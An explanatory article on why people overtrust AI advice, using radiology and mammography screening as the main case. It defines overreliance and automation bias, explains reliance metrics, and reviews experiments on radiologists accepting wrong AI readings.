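# Overtrust in AI advice: why people accept wrong or unfair recommendations, with radiology as the main case

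## What does it mean to trust AI advice too much?

Overtrust in AI advice means having more confidence in a system's recommendations than its accuracy warrants. The problem is worst when the system is usually right, because a user who has seen a long run of good recommendations has little reason to expect a bad one.

Suppose a radiologist at a breast clinic opens a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and the software displays a grade of BI-RADS 2, meaning a benign finding. She notices a small dense area with an irregular edge. Without the software, she would have graded it 4 and arranged a biopsy. But every grade she has checked this week was correct, so she looks again, decides that the edge is probably overlapping tissue, and enters a 2. The patient has a tumour but is told that her scan is clear.

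BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System, is the standard scale radiologists use to grade how suspicious a mammogram is. Grade 1 means there is nothing to report, and grade 2 means a benign finding. In both cases, the woman returns to routine screening. Grade 3 means the finding is probably benign and calls for another look after some months. Grades 4 and 5 mean suspicious and highly suspicious, and normally lead to a biopsy. (Grade 0 means the images are inadequate for a judgement, and grade 6 means a biopsy has already proved cancer.) The patient's grade was two points lower than one that would have led to a diagnosis.

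### Attitude and behaviour

*Trust* is a user's belief that she can depend on the AI's advice, while *reliance* is following the advice, whatever she believes about it. The two often go together, but not always. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, point out that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust. A radiologist with ninety scans still to read may accept a grade she doubts, and a colleague who thinks the software is excellent may still overrule it on a particular scan. Researchers would learn little from a trust questionnaire about how either of them handles a wrong grade.

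*Overtrust* is an attitude of having more confidence in an AI than its accuracy warrants, either on the task as a whole or on the case at hand. For example, software that grades 95 of 100 mammograms correctly warrants a good deal of confidence in general, but less on a scan of dense breast tissue if most of its five errors occur on such scans.

The remaining terms describe behaviour. *Overreliance* is accepting AI advice that is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting AI advice that is right. *Algorithm aversion* is discounting an algorithm's advice even though it is better than one's own judgement. *Appropriate reliance* is accepting advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, and calibrating reliance means moving users towards this.

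Appropriate reliance is a demanding standard. If the radiologist accepts all 100 grades from the software above, she gets 95 readings right. Raees and Papangelis would not call this appropriate reliance, because she has not told good advice from bad. Yet if she would have got only 90 right alone and cannot spot the five errors, accepting every grade is her best policy. She overrelies five times, but her patients are still better off. So a person can overrely on AI advice in a given case without having acted foolishly.

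*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) makes a similar point with a hypothetical junior doctor in a busy emergency department. Her department's guideline directs her to consult an AI system for patients with chest pain, and she believes its diagnoses are more accurate than the average cardiologist's. The system gives condition A a likelihood of 76%. A fits the symptoms, so she starts treatment for it. The patient actually has a rarer condition, for which that treatment is dangerous. Holm and colleagues argue that such overreliance is predictable even in conscientious staff and usually not negligent.

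*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other available evidence. Accepting one wrong suggestion does not prove automation bias, because the radiologist might have misread the dense area without the software too. The opening scene suggests automation bias because she had the evidence on the screen and would have acted on it unaided, but accepted the software's grade instead.

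### From the cockpit to the reading room

These ideas are older than today's AI. They come from research on aircraft, ships and industrial control rooms, where people supervise machines that nearly always work well. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) distinguishes three problems. "Misuse" is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor a system poorly or make biased decisions. "Disuse" is the neglect of automation that would have helped. "Abuse" occurs when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the people who must work with the result.

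An experiment soon afterwards measured the effect of misuse. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flight task, some with the help of a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the volunteers without it did better. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the participants were 80 students on a basic flight simulator, half of them with the aid, so the result does not carry over directly to professional pilots, let alone radiologists.

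It also left open whether the aid itself caused the errors or whether people simply grow careless at monitoring. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report from the late 1990s, addressed that question by comparing people with and without an aid on the same events. It attributed missed events to the presence of the aid rather than to a general tendency towards complacency. When the aid made no error, people who had it did modestly better than those without it. Both findings matter for medicine because an aid can improve performance on most cases and worsen it on the cases where the aid fails. Whether it helps overall depends on how often it fails and how much harm each failure does.

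In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) connected people's use of automation to how much they trust it. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted an automated navigation system too much and did not intervene when it malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators trusted automated controllers too little and rejected them, losing much of their potential benefit. Research in this tradition therefore aims for trust that matches what the machine can do.

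Medical researchers adopted the concept of automation bias and its division of errors into two kinds. A *commission error* is acting on a wrong suggestion. For example, the software marks a harmless calcium deposit, the radiologist reports it as suspicious, and a healthy woman has a biopsy. An *omission error* is failing to act because the AI gave no warning. For example, the software marks nothing, so the radiologist checks the scan less carefully than she otherwise would and misses a clearly visible tumour. In 2021, Holm and colleagues described automation bias as quite prevalent in medical decisions, both in experiments and in practice.

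The distinction between commission and omission errors depends on what the software did, and either kind can lead to the same harm to the patient. In the opening scene, the radiologist followed the software's explicit grade and missed a cancer, which is technically a commission error. If the software had been the kind that only places marks, missing the same tumour would have been an omission error.

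### Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

Whether a radiologist relies too much on a tool depends on how good the tool is, which a single accuracy figure can't show. *Sensitivity* is the share of diseased cases that a test correctly calls positive. *Specificity* is the share of healthy cases that it correctly calls negative. *Prevalence* is the share of examined people who have the disease. It is very low in screening, which examines people without symptoms.

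MASAI, a large Swedish trial, shows how the three are related. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the trial's figures for women who received standard double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Sensitivity was 73.8% and specificity was 98.5%. The radiologists found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, and another 1.76 per 1,000 were found between screening rounds. For 10,000 women, that is about 68 cancers, of which the radiologists found 50. They also called back 1.5% of the roughly 9,932 women without cancer, or about 150 women. So about three in four of the women they called back had no cancer, despite the 98.5% specificity.

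Low prevalence also makes it hard to learn from experience how far to trust a tool. Software that called every one of those mammograms healthy would be right 99.3% of the time but find no cancers. Software as good as the Swedish readers would be wrong in about one of every 550 all-clears. A radiologist could agree with its all-clears for days without meeting an error, and she would learn almost nothing about how it performs on the seven women in a thousand who have cancer.

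### Where the AI sits

The oldest tools of this sort are *computer-aided detection* (CAD) programs, which mark suspicious areas on a scan for the radiologist to check. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) identifies ImageChecker, a CAD product for mammography that dates from 1998, as the first radiology device on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list of AI devices. Newer software may also grade the whole scan or estimate the risk of cancer. Its output can enter the radiologist's work at four points, and a wrong output can reach the report in a different way from each.

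| Place of the AI | What happens | How an error can get through |
|---|---|---|
| During the reading | Marks or a grade appear when the radiologist first looks at the scan | The output directs her attention before she has formed a view of her own |
| After the reading | She records or at least forms a judgement, then sees the output | She drops a correct finding, or adds a false one, to match the software |
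| Before the reading | The software sorts the scans, and its score sets their order or the number of readers | A tumour among the "low-risk" scans gets a later or lighter look |
| In place of one of two readers | The software supplies one reading and a radiologist the other; a disagreement goes to a further decision | The person who settles the disagreement sides with the software when it is wrong |

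A clinic can combine these, for instance by sorting scans with a risk score and then displaying the score during the reading. Software that works without a specialist reader falls outside all four. Sánchez describes a trial in which such a system checked 900 people with diabetes for retinal damage, with a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. No specialist checked its readings at the point of care, so no one there could rely on it too much or catch a mistake.

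### How common the tools are

Most of the AI medical devices that American regulators have allowed onto the market are for radiology. Eadicicco, in *This job has become the ultimate case study for why AI won't replace human workers*, reported for CNN in February 2026 that radiology accounted for 1,041 of 1,357 devices. By September, the FDA's list had grown to 1,614 entries, 1,230 of them (76%) in radiology, according to Mesko (2026) in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. IntuitionLabs gives the same total and says the FDA updated the list on 4 September to include decisions up to 29 June.

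These numbers measure the supply of devices, not their use. The FDA cautions that the list is not exhaustive, and GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) notes of its own count that an authorisation does not show that any hospital uses the device. Not every radiology device advises on a diagnosis, either. The specialists Eadicicco interviewed described AI that prioritises scans, improves image quality or helps to summarise reports. Overreliance on an image sharpened by AI differs from overreliance on a grade given by AI, and has been studied less.

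Authorisation is also poor evidence of what happens when a doctor and a device work together. By Mesko's count, 1,553 of the 1,614 devices came through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market in intended use, technology and tested performance (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). That comparison does not require a new clinical trial. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and publications for every device cleared up to early December 2025 and found only three with an evaluation of outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

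### Wrong about a case, unfair across cases

The wrong BI-RADS grade is an error in a single piece of advice. A biopsy or the passage of time will show that the patient had cancer and that the grade should have been higher. Advice can also be unfair, which is a fault in a pattern across many cases. An unfair system makes more errors for one group than for another, or treats people differently when they are alike in every way that should matter.

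Suppose that software finds 85 of every 100 cancers in one group of women and 75 of every 100 in another. A radiologist who reviews one missed tumour from the second group sees nothing unusual, because the software misses similar tumours in the first group too. The gap appears only when someone counts misses over many patients and compares the groups. Holm and colleagues warn that errors may be far more likely in groups that are under-represented in the training data, such as ethnic minorities, women and people with disabilities. They cite an American algorithm for allocating health care under which Black patients were far less likely to get a referral than equally sick white patients.

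The two faults can occur separately. A tool that misses one cancer in five in every group is often wrong but not unfair in this sense, while a tool with an excellent average may work well for the majority and fail a small minority badly. Checking each scan carefully offers some protection against a wrong grade, because the evidence is on the screen. It offers much less protection against unfairness, particularly when the software uses features that people cannot see. Eadicicco mentions a 2022 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which AI accurately predicted patients' race from X-rays, which radiologists cannot do.

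A recruiter who receives a ranked shortlist from hiring software has no equivalent of the biopsy that can confirm or refute a radiologist's reading. Several applicants could do the job well, and nobody finds out how the rejected ones would have performed. The recruiter can defend each recommendation she accepts. But if the software consistently ranks women slightly below equally qualified men, she may accept a hundred defensible recommendations, none of them clearly wrong, and still produce a discriminatory result.

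## How is overreliance measured?

Researchers measure overreliance by counting decisions. For each one, they need to know what the AI advised, what the person decided and what the right answer was. Asking people how much they relied on the AI is quicker but a poor substitute. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their reliance correlated only moderately with how often they followed the AI's recommendations (r = 0.425), explaining about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

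### Four outcomes

In a yes/no task, such as deciding whether to call a woman back after a mammogram, the AI's advice is either right or wrong, and the radiologist either accepts or overrides it.

| | She accepts the advice | She overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | Correct decision | Error (underreliance) |
| The AI is wrong | Error (overreliance) | Correct decision |

Overreliance is easiest to calculate when a radiologist has only two options, because on a longer scale such as BI-RADS she can reject the AI's wrong grade and still choose another wrong one.

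Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, set out how the outcomes add up. With each outcome as a share of all decisions:

AI accuracy = right advice accepted + right advice overridden

Final accuracy = right advice accepted + wrong advice overridden

Subtracting the first line from the second shows that overriding the AI leads to fewer errors than accepting all its advice only if more than half of the overrides reject wrong advice.

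Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that is right in seven of ten decisions. Someone who accepts all its advice gets seven right, and someone who rejects it all gets three right. A person who accepts seven recommendations and overrides three has a 70% acceptance rate, but her accuracy depends on which three she overrides. She gets all ten decisions right if she overrides the AI's three errors, but only four if she overrides three correct recommendations.

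### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The simplest measure of reliance is the *agreement rate*:

Agreement rate = decisions that match the AI's advice ÷ all decisions

An invented example shows the problem with this measure. A radiologist reads 200 mammograms and records "call back" or "clear" for each one before she sees the software's answer. She and the software agree on 180 scans, and she leaves those decisions alone. They disagree on the other 20. Biopsies and follow-up later show that the software was right about 12 of these and her first answer was right about 8. She had switched to the software's answer on 9 of the 12 scans it got right and 6 of the 8 it got wrong.

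Her final decisions match the software's on 195 of 200 scans, an agreement rate of 97.5%. The rate would have been 90% even if she had ignored the software completely, because two competent readers agree about most mammograms. A high agreement rate alone therefore does not prove reliance, since a person may match the AI because it persuaded them or because they reached the same answer independently. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, make this objection even to studies that count agreement with right and wrong advice separately.

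The *switch fraction* avoids this problem by looking only at disagreements:

Switch fraction = decisions changed to match the AI ÷ decisions where the two first disagreed

The radiologist switched on 15 of 20 scans, or 75%. This is evidence that the software influenced her, but it doesn't show whether her decisions improved. Someone who switched only when the AI was right could have the same switch fraction as someone who switched only when it was wrong.

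For numerical judgements, such as a percentage risk of cancer, researchers can use the *weight of advice*:

Weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

If a radiologist first puts the risk at 10%, the software puts it at 50% and she settles on 40%, she has moved 30 points across a 40-point gap, so the weight of advice is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it in full. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review prints the fraction upside down, which would make the weight undefined for anyone who ignored the advice.) Unlike a switch fraction, the weight captures partial movement, but neither measure shows whether the advice was good. Moving three-quarters of the way towards a terrible estimate also scores 0.75. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice.

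### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that account for whether the person or the AI was right. Like the switch fraction, they require the person to make a judgement before seeing the AI's advice, and they exclude cases where that judgement already matched the advice.

Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to match right advice ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

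Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

The radiologist's relative AI reliance is 9 ÷ 12, or 75%. Her relative self-reliance is 2 ÷ 8, or 25%. Together, these figures show that she switched to the software's answer three times in four, whether it was right or wrong. She gave its advice a lot of weight but showed no ability to tell when it was right. A radiologist who could always tell would score 100% on both measures.

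Reporting both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance also helps keep researchers from mistaking a gain in one for an overall improvement. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, a 2024 experiment, found higher relative AI reliance when explanations included examples than when they only listed the features behind the advice. But people who saw examples had lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation.

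One gap in the pair is that it leaves out wrong advice that matches the person's own first answer. Suppose the 180 scans on which the radiologist and the software agreed include two tumours that both missed. She accepted wrong advice on those two scans as well, so on the usual definition she overrelied on eight scans rather than six. Schemmer and colleagues exclude the two because she would have missed the tumours anyway. The result for the patients is the same, but the software led her to change a correct reading to a wrong one only in the other six cases. Researchers have not settled on one definition. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten count how often people accepted right and wrong advice, ten use Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two use a scheme that names all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer.

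Requiring a first judgement can also change the behaviour being studied, because people may stick to an answer they have already committed to. Schoeffer and colleagues note that people doing AI-assisted work often make no independent first decision, and this applies in the clinic too. Requiring one is a particular problem when measuring omission errors. If the software's marks appear as soon as the scan opens, a radiologist may never look properly at an unmarked corner that contains a tumour. If she has to read the scan unaided first, she may find it. The experiment would then show good self-reliance, even though the tool causes missed tumours in ordinary use.

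Overreliance rates from different studies are hard to compare without knowing what the researchers divided by. The radiologist gave up a correct reading for a wrong one six times. That is 75% of the cases where she was right and the software was wrong, 30% of all disagreements, and 3% of all scans. All three figures are correct, and any of them could appear in an abstract as "the overreliance rate".

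All these measures also require a known right answer. For a mammogram, a biopsy or a later scan can usually provide one. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that a chatbot's text can be partly right or concern a matter of opinion. Hiring decisions seldom have a clear right answer either. To trace overreliance over time, Ibrahim and colleagues had three AI models label 1,339 reports in a public database of AI incidents, then counted those in which people had relied on a system without adequate checks. Such a count can show a trend in reported harm but not the rate of overreliance, because nobody files a report when a user catches the error.

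### A better score with fewer errors caught

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why a single score is not enough. The researchers asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. The participants had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, but none were dealers or professional appraisers. Each saw 16 listings with photographs, technical data and advice from GPT-5.1, a large language model (an AI that produces text) that can also interpret images. Three car experts had determined the right answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right about 12 of the 16, or 75%.

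The AI was *multi-modal*, meaning it combined more than one kind of data. One group of 60 participants saw only its overall verdict. Another 60 saw the most detailed of four displays, which gave separate verdicts from the photographs and the technical data as well as the overall verdict, each with a short explanation. The last column below shows an imaginary participant who always accepts the AI's advice.

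| | Overall verdict only | Richest display | Accepting every verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 67.8% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Wrong advice overridden | 43.8% | 35.4% | 0% |
| Correct decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% | 75% |

The bottom row is a weighted average of the two above it. With only the overall verdict, the score is 0.75 × 0.678 + 0.25 × 0.438 = 61.8%. With the richest display, it is 0.75 × 0.774 + 0.25 × 0.354 = 66.9%. People accepted more right advice, which added 7.2 points to the score, but caught fewer errors, which subtracted 2.1. The gain was larger because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice.

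Mishra and colleagues call the share of correct decisions "appropriate reliance", although they also break it down into the four outcomes. The label is generous, because someone who accepted every verdict without looking at the cars would have scored 75%, higher than any of the four groups, while missing every wrong verdict.

The richer display helped people only slightly to distinguish good advice from bad. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) recommends separating two sources of loss: following the AI too often or too seldom, and failing to recognise when to follow it. We can make a simple calculation in the same spirit. The group that saw only the overall verdict accepted 64.9% of all advice. Accepting that share at random would have made 57.5% of their decisions correct, so their judgement about individual cars added a little over 4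 percentage points. The group with the richest display accepted 74.2%. Accepting that share at random would have made 62.1% of their decisions correct, so their judgement added a little under 5 points. Roughly nine-tenths of the improvement between the groups came from accepting more advice, whatever its quality.

The evidence that people caught fewer errors is weaker than the evidence that they accepted more advice. Differences across the four displays in how people handled wrong advice were not statistically significant (p = 0.218). When Mishra and colleagues combined the groups that saw separate verdicts and compared them with the groups that did not, justified overrides fell from 41.9% without the verdicts to 35.8% with them, a barely significant difference (p = 0.040). The richer display may have made people worse at catching errors, but there is no sign that it made them better.

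This may be because participants apparently took agreement between the photograph verdict and the data verdict as confirmation. When the two verdicts agreed, displaying them made people accept correct advice more often (80.0%, up from 70.8%) and override wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). When the verdicts disagreed, displaying them changed almost nothing. But agreement did not make the advice more likely to be correct, because the researchers had selected listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model.

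Across all groups, people overrode 30.5% of the AI's advice. The advice they overrode was right in 20.8% of all cases and wrong in 9.7%. Fewer than a third of their overrides were therefore justified, when more than half had to be for them to do better than the AI. The experiment can't show whether the advice helped them, because every group received it. It also didn't record what participants thought before they saw the advice, so someone who accepted a wrong verdict on a car may already have held the same view.

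### Two kinds of wrong advice in screening

In the used-car task, calling a fair price too high was no worse than the opposite mistake. In screening, however, a false alarm and a missed cancer have very different consequences, and false alarms are far more common. In an illustrative example, 60 of 10,000 women screened have cancer, and the AI's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
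|---|---|---|---|
| The AI flags the scan | 54 | 994 | 1,048 |
| The AI clears the scan | 6 | 8,946 | 8,952 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

The AI gives the right answer for 9,000 of the 10,000 women, or 90%, but that is the wrong level of confidence to place in either kind of result. It is wrong in about 1 of every 1,500 scans it clears, and only about 1 in 19 of the women it flags has cancer. A radiologist who trusted both results equally would trust the flags far too much, the all-clears too little, or both.

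An overall measure of overreliance could hide missed cancers here. The AI gives wrong advice on 1,000 scans, of which 994 are false alarms and six are false all-clears. If a radiologist overrides 900 of the false alarms but accepts all six false all-clears, she has overridden 90% of the wrong advice, an excellent result by any of the measures above. But she has also missed every cancer that the AI missed. Studies of screening therefore have to report responses to false alarms and false all-clears separately.

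### When is it reasonable to follow the AI?

Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern that a person could recognise, from random errors, which don't. If an AI makes only random errors, people are most accurate when they always follow it if it is better than they are on average, and never follow it if it is worse. The software that graded 95 of 100 mammograms correctly is an example of an AI that is better on average than the people using it.

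If some of the software's errors are systematic, a radiologist can do better by judging case by case. She might learn that it makes more errors on dense tissue and examine those scans more carefully. But that only helps if she can recognise the errors. The car buyers had photographs and data, and they still overrode good advice twice as often as bad advice.

In the screening example, it is reasonable to accept an all-clear on a scan where the radiologist sees nothing unusual. Rejecting it would mean overruling advice that is right about 1,499 times in 1,500, with no evidence against it. It is harder to decide how closely she should look before accepting. A careful second look at all 8,952 cleared scans could find at most six cancers, would take many hours, and would probably lead her to call back some healthy women. It might still be worthwhile, because a missed cancer can be fatal. Accuracy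 figures alone can't determine this, because the answer also depends on how many hours and false alarms one earlier diagnosis is worth.

Accepting every flag would be unreasonable, because it would call back 994 healthy women, about 10% of those screened, compared with 1.5% for the Swedish radiologists in the MASAI trial.

The calculation changes once the radiologist has evidence of her own, such as the irregular edge in the opening scene. Suppose, for illustration, that such an edge is 100 times as common among the cancers that the AI clears as among the healthy scans it clears. Before she noticed the edge, the odds of cancer were 6 to 8,946. Now they are 600 to 8,946, or about 1 chance in 16. That is slightly higher than the risk for a woman whose scan the AI flags, so if the radiologist would investigate a flagged scan, she should investigate this one too. The software's excellent record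 with all-clears still holds for cleared scans on average, but a scan with this edge carries a higher risk.

This is also why one accepted error does not prove overtrust. A radiologist may correctly believe that about 1 in 1,500 of the illustrative AI's all-clears is wrong. If she accepts the all-clears on unremarkable scans, she will sometimes send a woman with cancer home. Accepting those wrong all-clears is overreliance, even though her belief was accurate and her policy may have been sensible. Overtrust would show up as a belief that the AI almost never misses a cancer, or a habit of treating scans with visible warning signs as if they carried the average risk.

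Even several accepted errors may show little about how often a person accepts wrong advice. Each participant in the used-car experiment saw only four pieces of wrong advice. Someone who catches 40% of such errors on average would still accept all four about 13% of the time, if each case were independent. In the screening example, a radiologist who reads 5,000 scans a year would see only about three wrong all-clears. Researchers therefore test radiologists on sets of scans with many more AI errors than they would see in a clinic, though people may watch more closely for errors when they are common.

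## How often do radiologists follow wrong AI readings in experiments?

In experiments, radiologists make far more mistakes when the AI's reading is wrong than when it is right. Only some of the studies can show whether radiologists also do worse with a wrong AI reading than they would with no AI.

### Wrong advice compared with right advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale with help from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggested grades. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

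| Experience | Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment has no figure for reading without AI suggestions, so the 80% is not a measure of the radiologists' normal accuracy. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes the accuracy of the most experienced group as falling from 82% to 45.5%, but both figures come from readings with a suggestion on the screen, and they concern different mammograms.

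Right suggestions probably helped, but how much they helped, and how much wrong ones hurt, depends on how accurate the radiologists would have been on their own. If the inexperienced radiologists would have graded 60% of the mammograms correctly without suggestions, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. If they would have graded 70% correctly, the gain would be about 10 points and the loss about 50. The results are consistent with either baseline. The inexperienced group's 19.8% accuracy with wrong suggestions also doesn't mean that they accepted the other 80.2% of those suggestions, since some of their wrong grades may have differed from the suggested ones.

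The figures show that most of the radiologists used the suggestions poorly. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have graded 70% of the 40 test mammograms correctly. If the percentages refer to those mammograms, the inexperienced group graded about 62% correctly overall, and the very experienced group about 71%.

A larger study by an overlapping team, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), found a similar gap. It recruited 92 radiologists online, two-thirds from Iran and the rest from Europe. Each graded both breasts on 15 mammograms, for a total of 2,760 decisions. The supposed AI was wrong about 8 of the 30 breasts, usually by one BI-RADS grade and never by more than two. The radiologists graded 78% of breasts correctly when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Overall, they were right 64% of the time,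 compared with 73% for the suggestions. When they disagreed with a suggestion, they were correct in only 30% of cases, well short of the half they needed for their overrides to improve accuracy.

This experiment also lacks a true baseline. The radiologists had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion, and they did so for 84% of the mammograms. Their accuracy was 61% when they didn't look and 65% when they did. But they chose when to look, and most of their correct decisions without looking were on breasts that were clearly normal or clearly abnormal. The 61% therefore doesn't show how accurate they would have been without the suggestion on the mammograms where they chose to see it.

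Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues also tested whether explanations or a more critical attitude would help. One group saw only the suggested grade. Another could also open a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing which areas of the breast had supposedly led to the grade. A third could open the heatmap and a chart of features such as the shape and margin of a lesion. Four more groups had all of this material, and three of them first watched a video about medical AI: one on its strengths, one on its weaknesses, and one on both.

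None of it made a significant difference to the radiologists' errors. Radiologists opened the heatmaps in 83% of the cases where they could, which was often enough for a fair test. They looked at the charts for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases, which was not. With 92 people spread over seven groups, the study could also easily have missed a modest benefit.

### The same scans with and without AI

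To measure how wrong advice affects a radiologist, researchers need to know how she reads the same scan without it. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decide for each X-ray whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer.

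The first session had no AI. In the other three, a label of "normal" or "abnormal" appeared on each image, and the experimenter read it aloud. The radiologists believed the labels came from a different AI program each time, but the researchers had written them and used the same ones throughout. Of the 90 labels, 78 were right, four were "normal" for images showing cancer, and eight were "abnormal" for healthy scans. Bernstein and colleagues left one of the six radiologists out of the analysis for partly seeing through the cover story.

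In one of the three sessions with AI, the radiologists were told that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file. In another, they were told that it would not be saved. In the third, they were told that it would stay in the file, and a box outlined the suspicious area whenever the label was "abnormal". The table covers only the 12 X-rays with wrong labels.

| Session | Cancers labelled "normal" that radiologists missed | Healthy scans labelled "abnormal" that radiologists sent for follow-up |
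|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with a box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The comparison is much cleaner than in the mammography studies, but the sample is small. Five radiologists and four cancers make 20 readings per session, so the 2.7% is a statistical model's estimate, equal to about half a reading. Its 95% confidence interval is 0.4% to 16.0%, and the interval for the worst session is 21.5% to 46.9%. Wrong labels clearly led to more missed cancers, but the estimate of a twelvefold increase is unreliable.

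The differences between the three AI sessions are even less certain. Keeping the result on file raised false positives from 80.5% to 86.0% (p = 0.03), perhaps because radiologists are reluctant to contradict a record that a lawyer might later read. The difference in missed cancers was not significant (p = 0.13). Radiologists missed fewer cancers in the session with boxes (p = 0.04), even though the AI called these cancers normal and so drew no box on them. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved effort that radiologists could then use on X-rays without one. The order of the sessions could also explain the result, because the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same X-rays for the fourth time.

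The labels were not simply harmful. On the 78 X-rays where they were right, the radiologists did better with them than without.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found the same mix of help and harm with commercial software. Nine readers checked 20 magnetic resonance scans of the brain's arteries for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall that can burst. They read each scan once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart. The researchers chose the scans so that on half of them the software had marked a harmless vessel as an aneurysm. These were real mistakes the software had made in a radiology practice in Munich.

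The false marks affected the three trainees most. Without the software, they were certain in 19 of 30 readings that there was no aneurysm at the marked spot, but with it they were certain in only 7. They also recommended follow-up MRI scans for 21 of these false findings, up from 9. Yet the same software raised the share of real aneurysms they found from 69% to 100%. Whether the software is worth using depends on how a clinic weighs needless scans against missed aneurysms, and on how often each occurs among its patients.

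*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a poor AI did little harm. Forty radiographers, the professionals who take X-ray images, and 54 radiography students looked for injuries and disease on X-rays of arms and hands. They gave an answer, then saw a heatmap and finally the AI's verdict. The model had performed well in the laboratory but was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study.

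Accuracy fell from 62.3% to 57.5% when the AI's verdict was wrong and rose from 49.2% to 62.6% when it was right, but only the rise was statistically significant. Several features of the study may have kept the fall small. Participants had already committed to an answer, and their trust in the AI fell during the study from about 4 to 3.3 on a scale of 0 to 5. Each saw only three examinations, 43% of them on a phone, and their unaided answers were barely better than chance, so many participants' accuracy had little room to fall.

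These results also show that comparing accuracy after right and wrong advice can mislead when there is no baseline. Before seeing the AI's verdicts, participants were 13 points less accurate on the examinations it got right than on those it got wrong. Afterwards they were 5 points more accurate on the examinations it got right, so the verdicts had shifted the difference by 18 points. Without the baseline, only the 5-point gap would have been visible, and the AI's influence would have looked negligible. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, differences between the mammograms could have made the gap look larger or smaller than the AI's actual influence.

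### Missing marks and false alarms

All the wrong advice described so far was explicit: a wrong grade, a wrong label or a mark on a healthy vessel. Following such advice is a commission error. Software can also lead to omission errors, in which a radiologist misses an abnormality that the software failed to mark.

The classic evidence on omission errors is an experiment that Alberdi and colleagues published in 2004. As Bernstein and colleagues describe it, one group read mammograms with CAD and another read them without it. For cancers that the CAD program failed to mark, 46% of the readings without CAD were correct, compared with 21% of those with it. Both groups saw the same images, and the readers with CAD could have ignored the program. But the groups consisted of different people, so some of the gap may have come from differences in skill.

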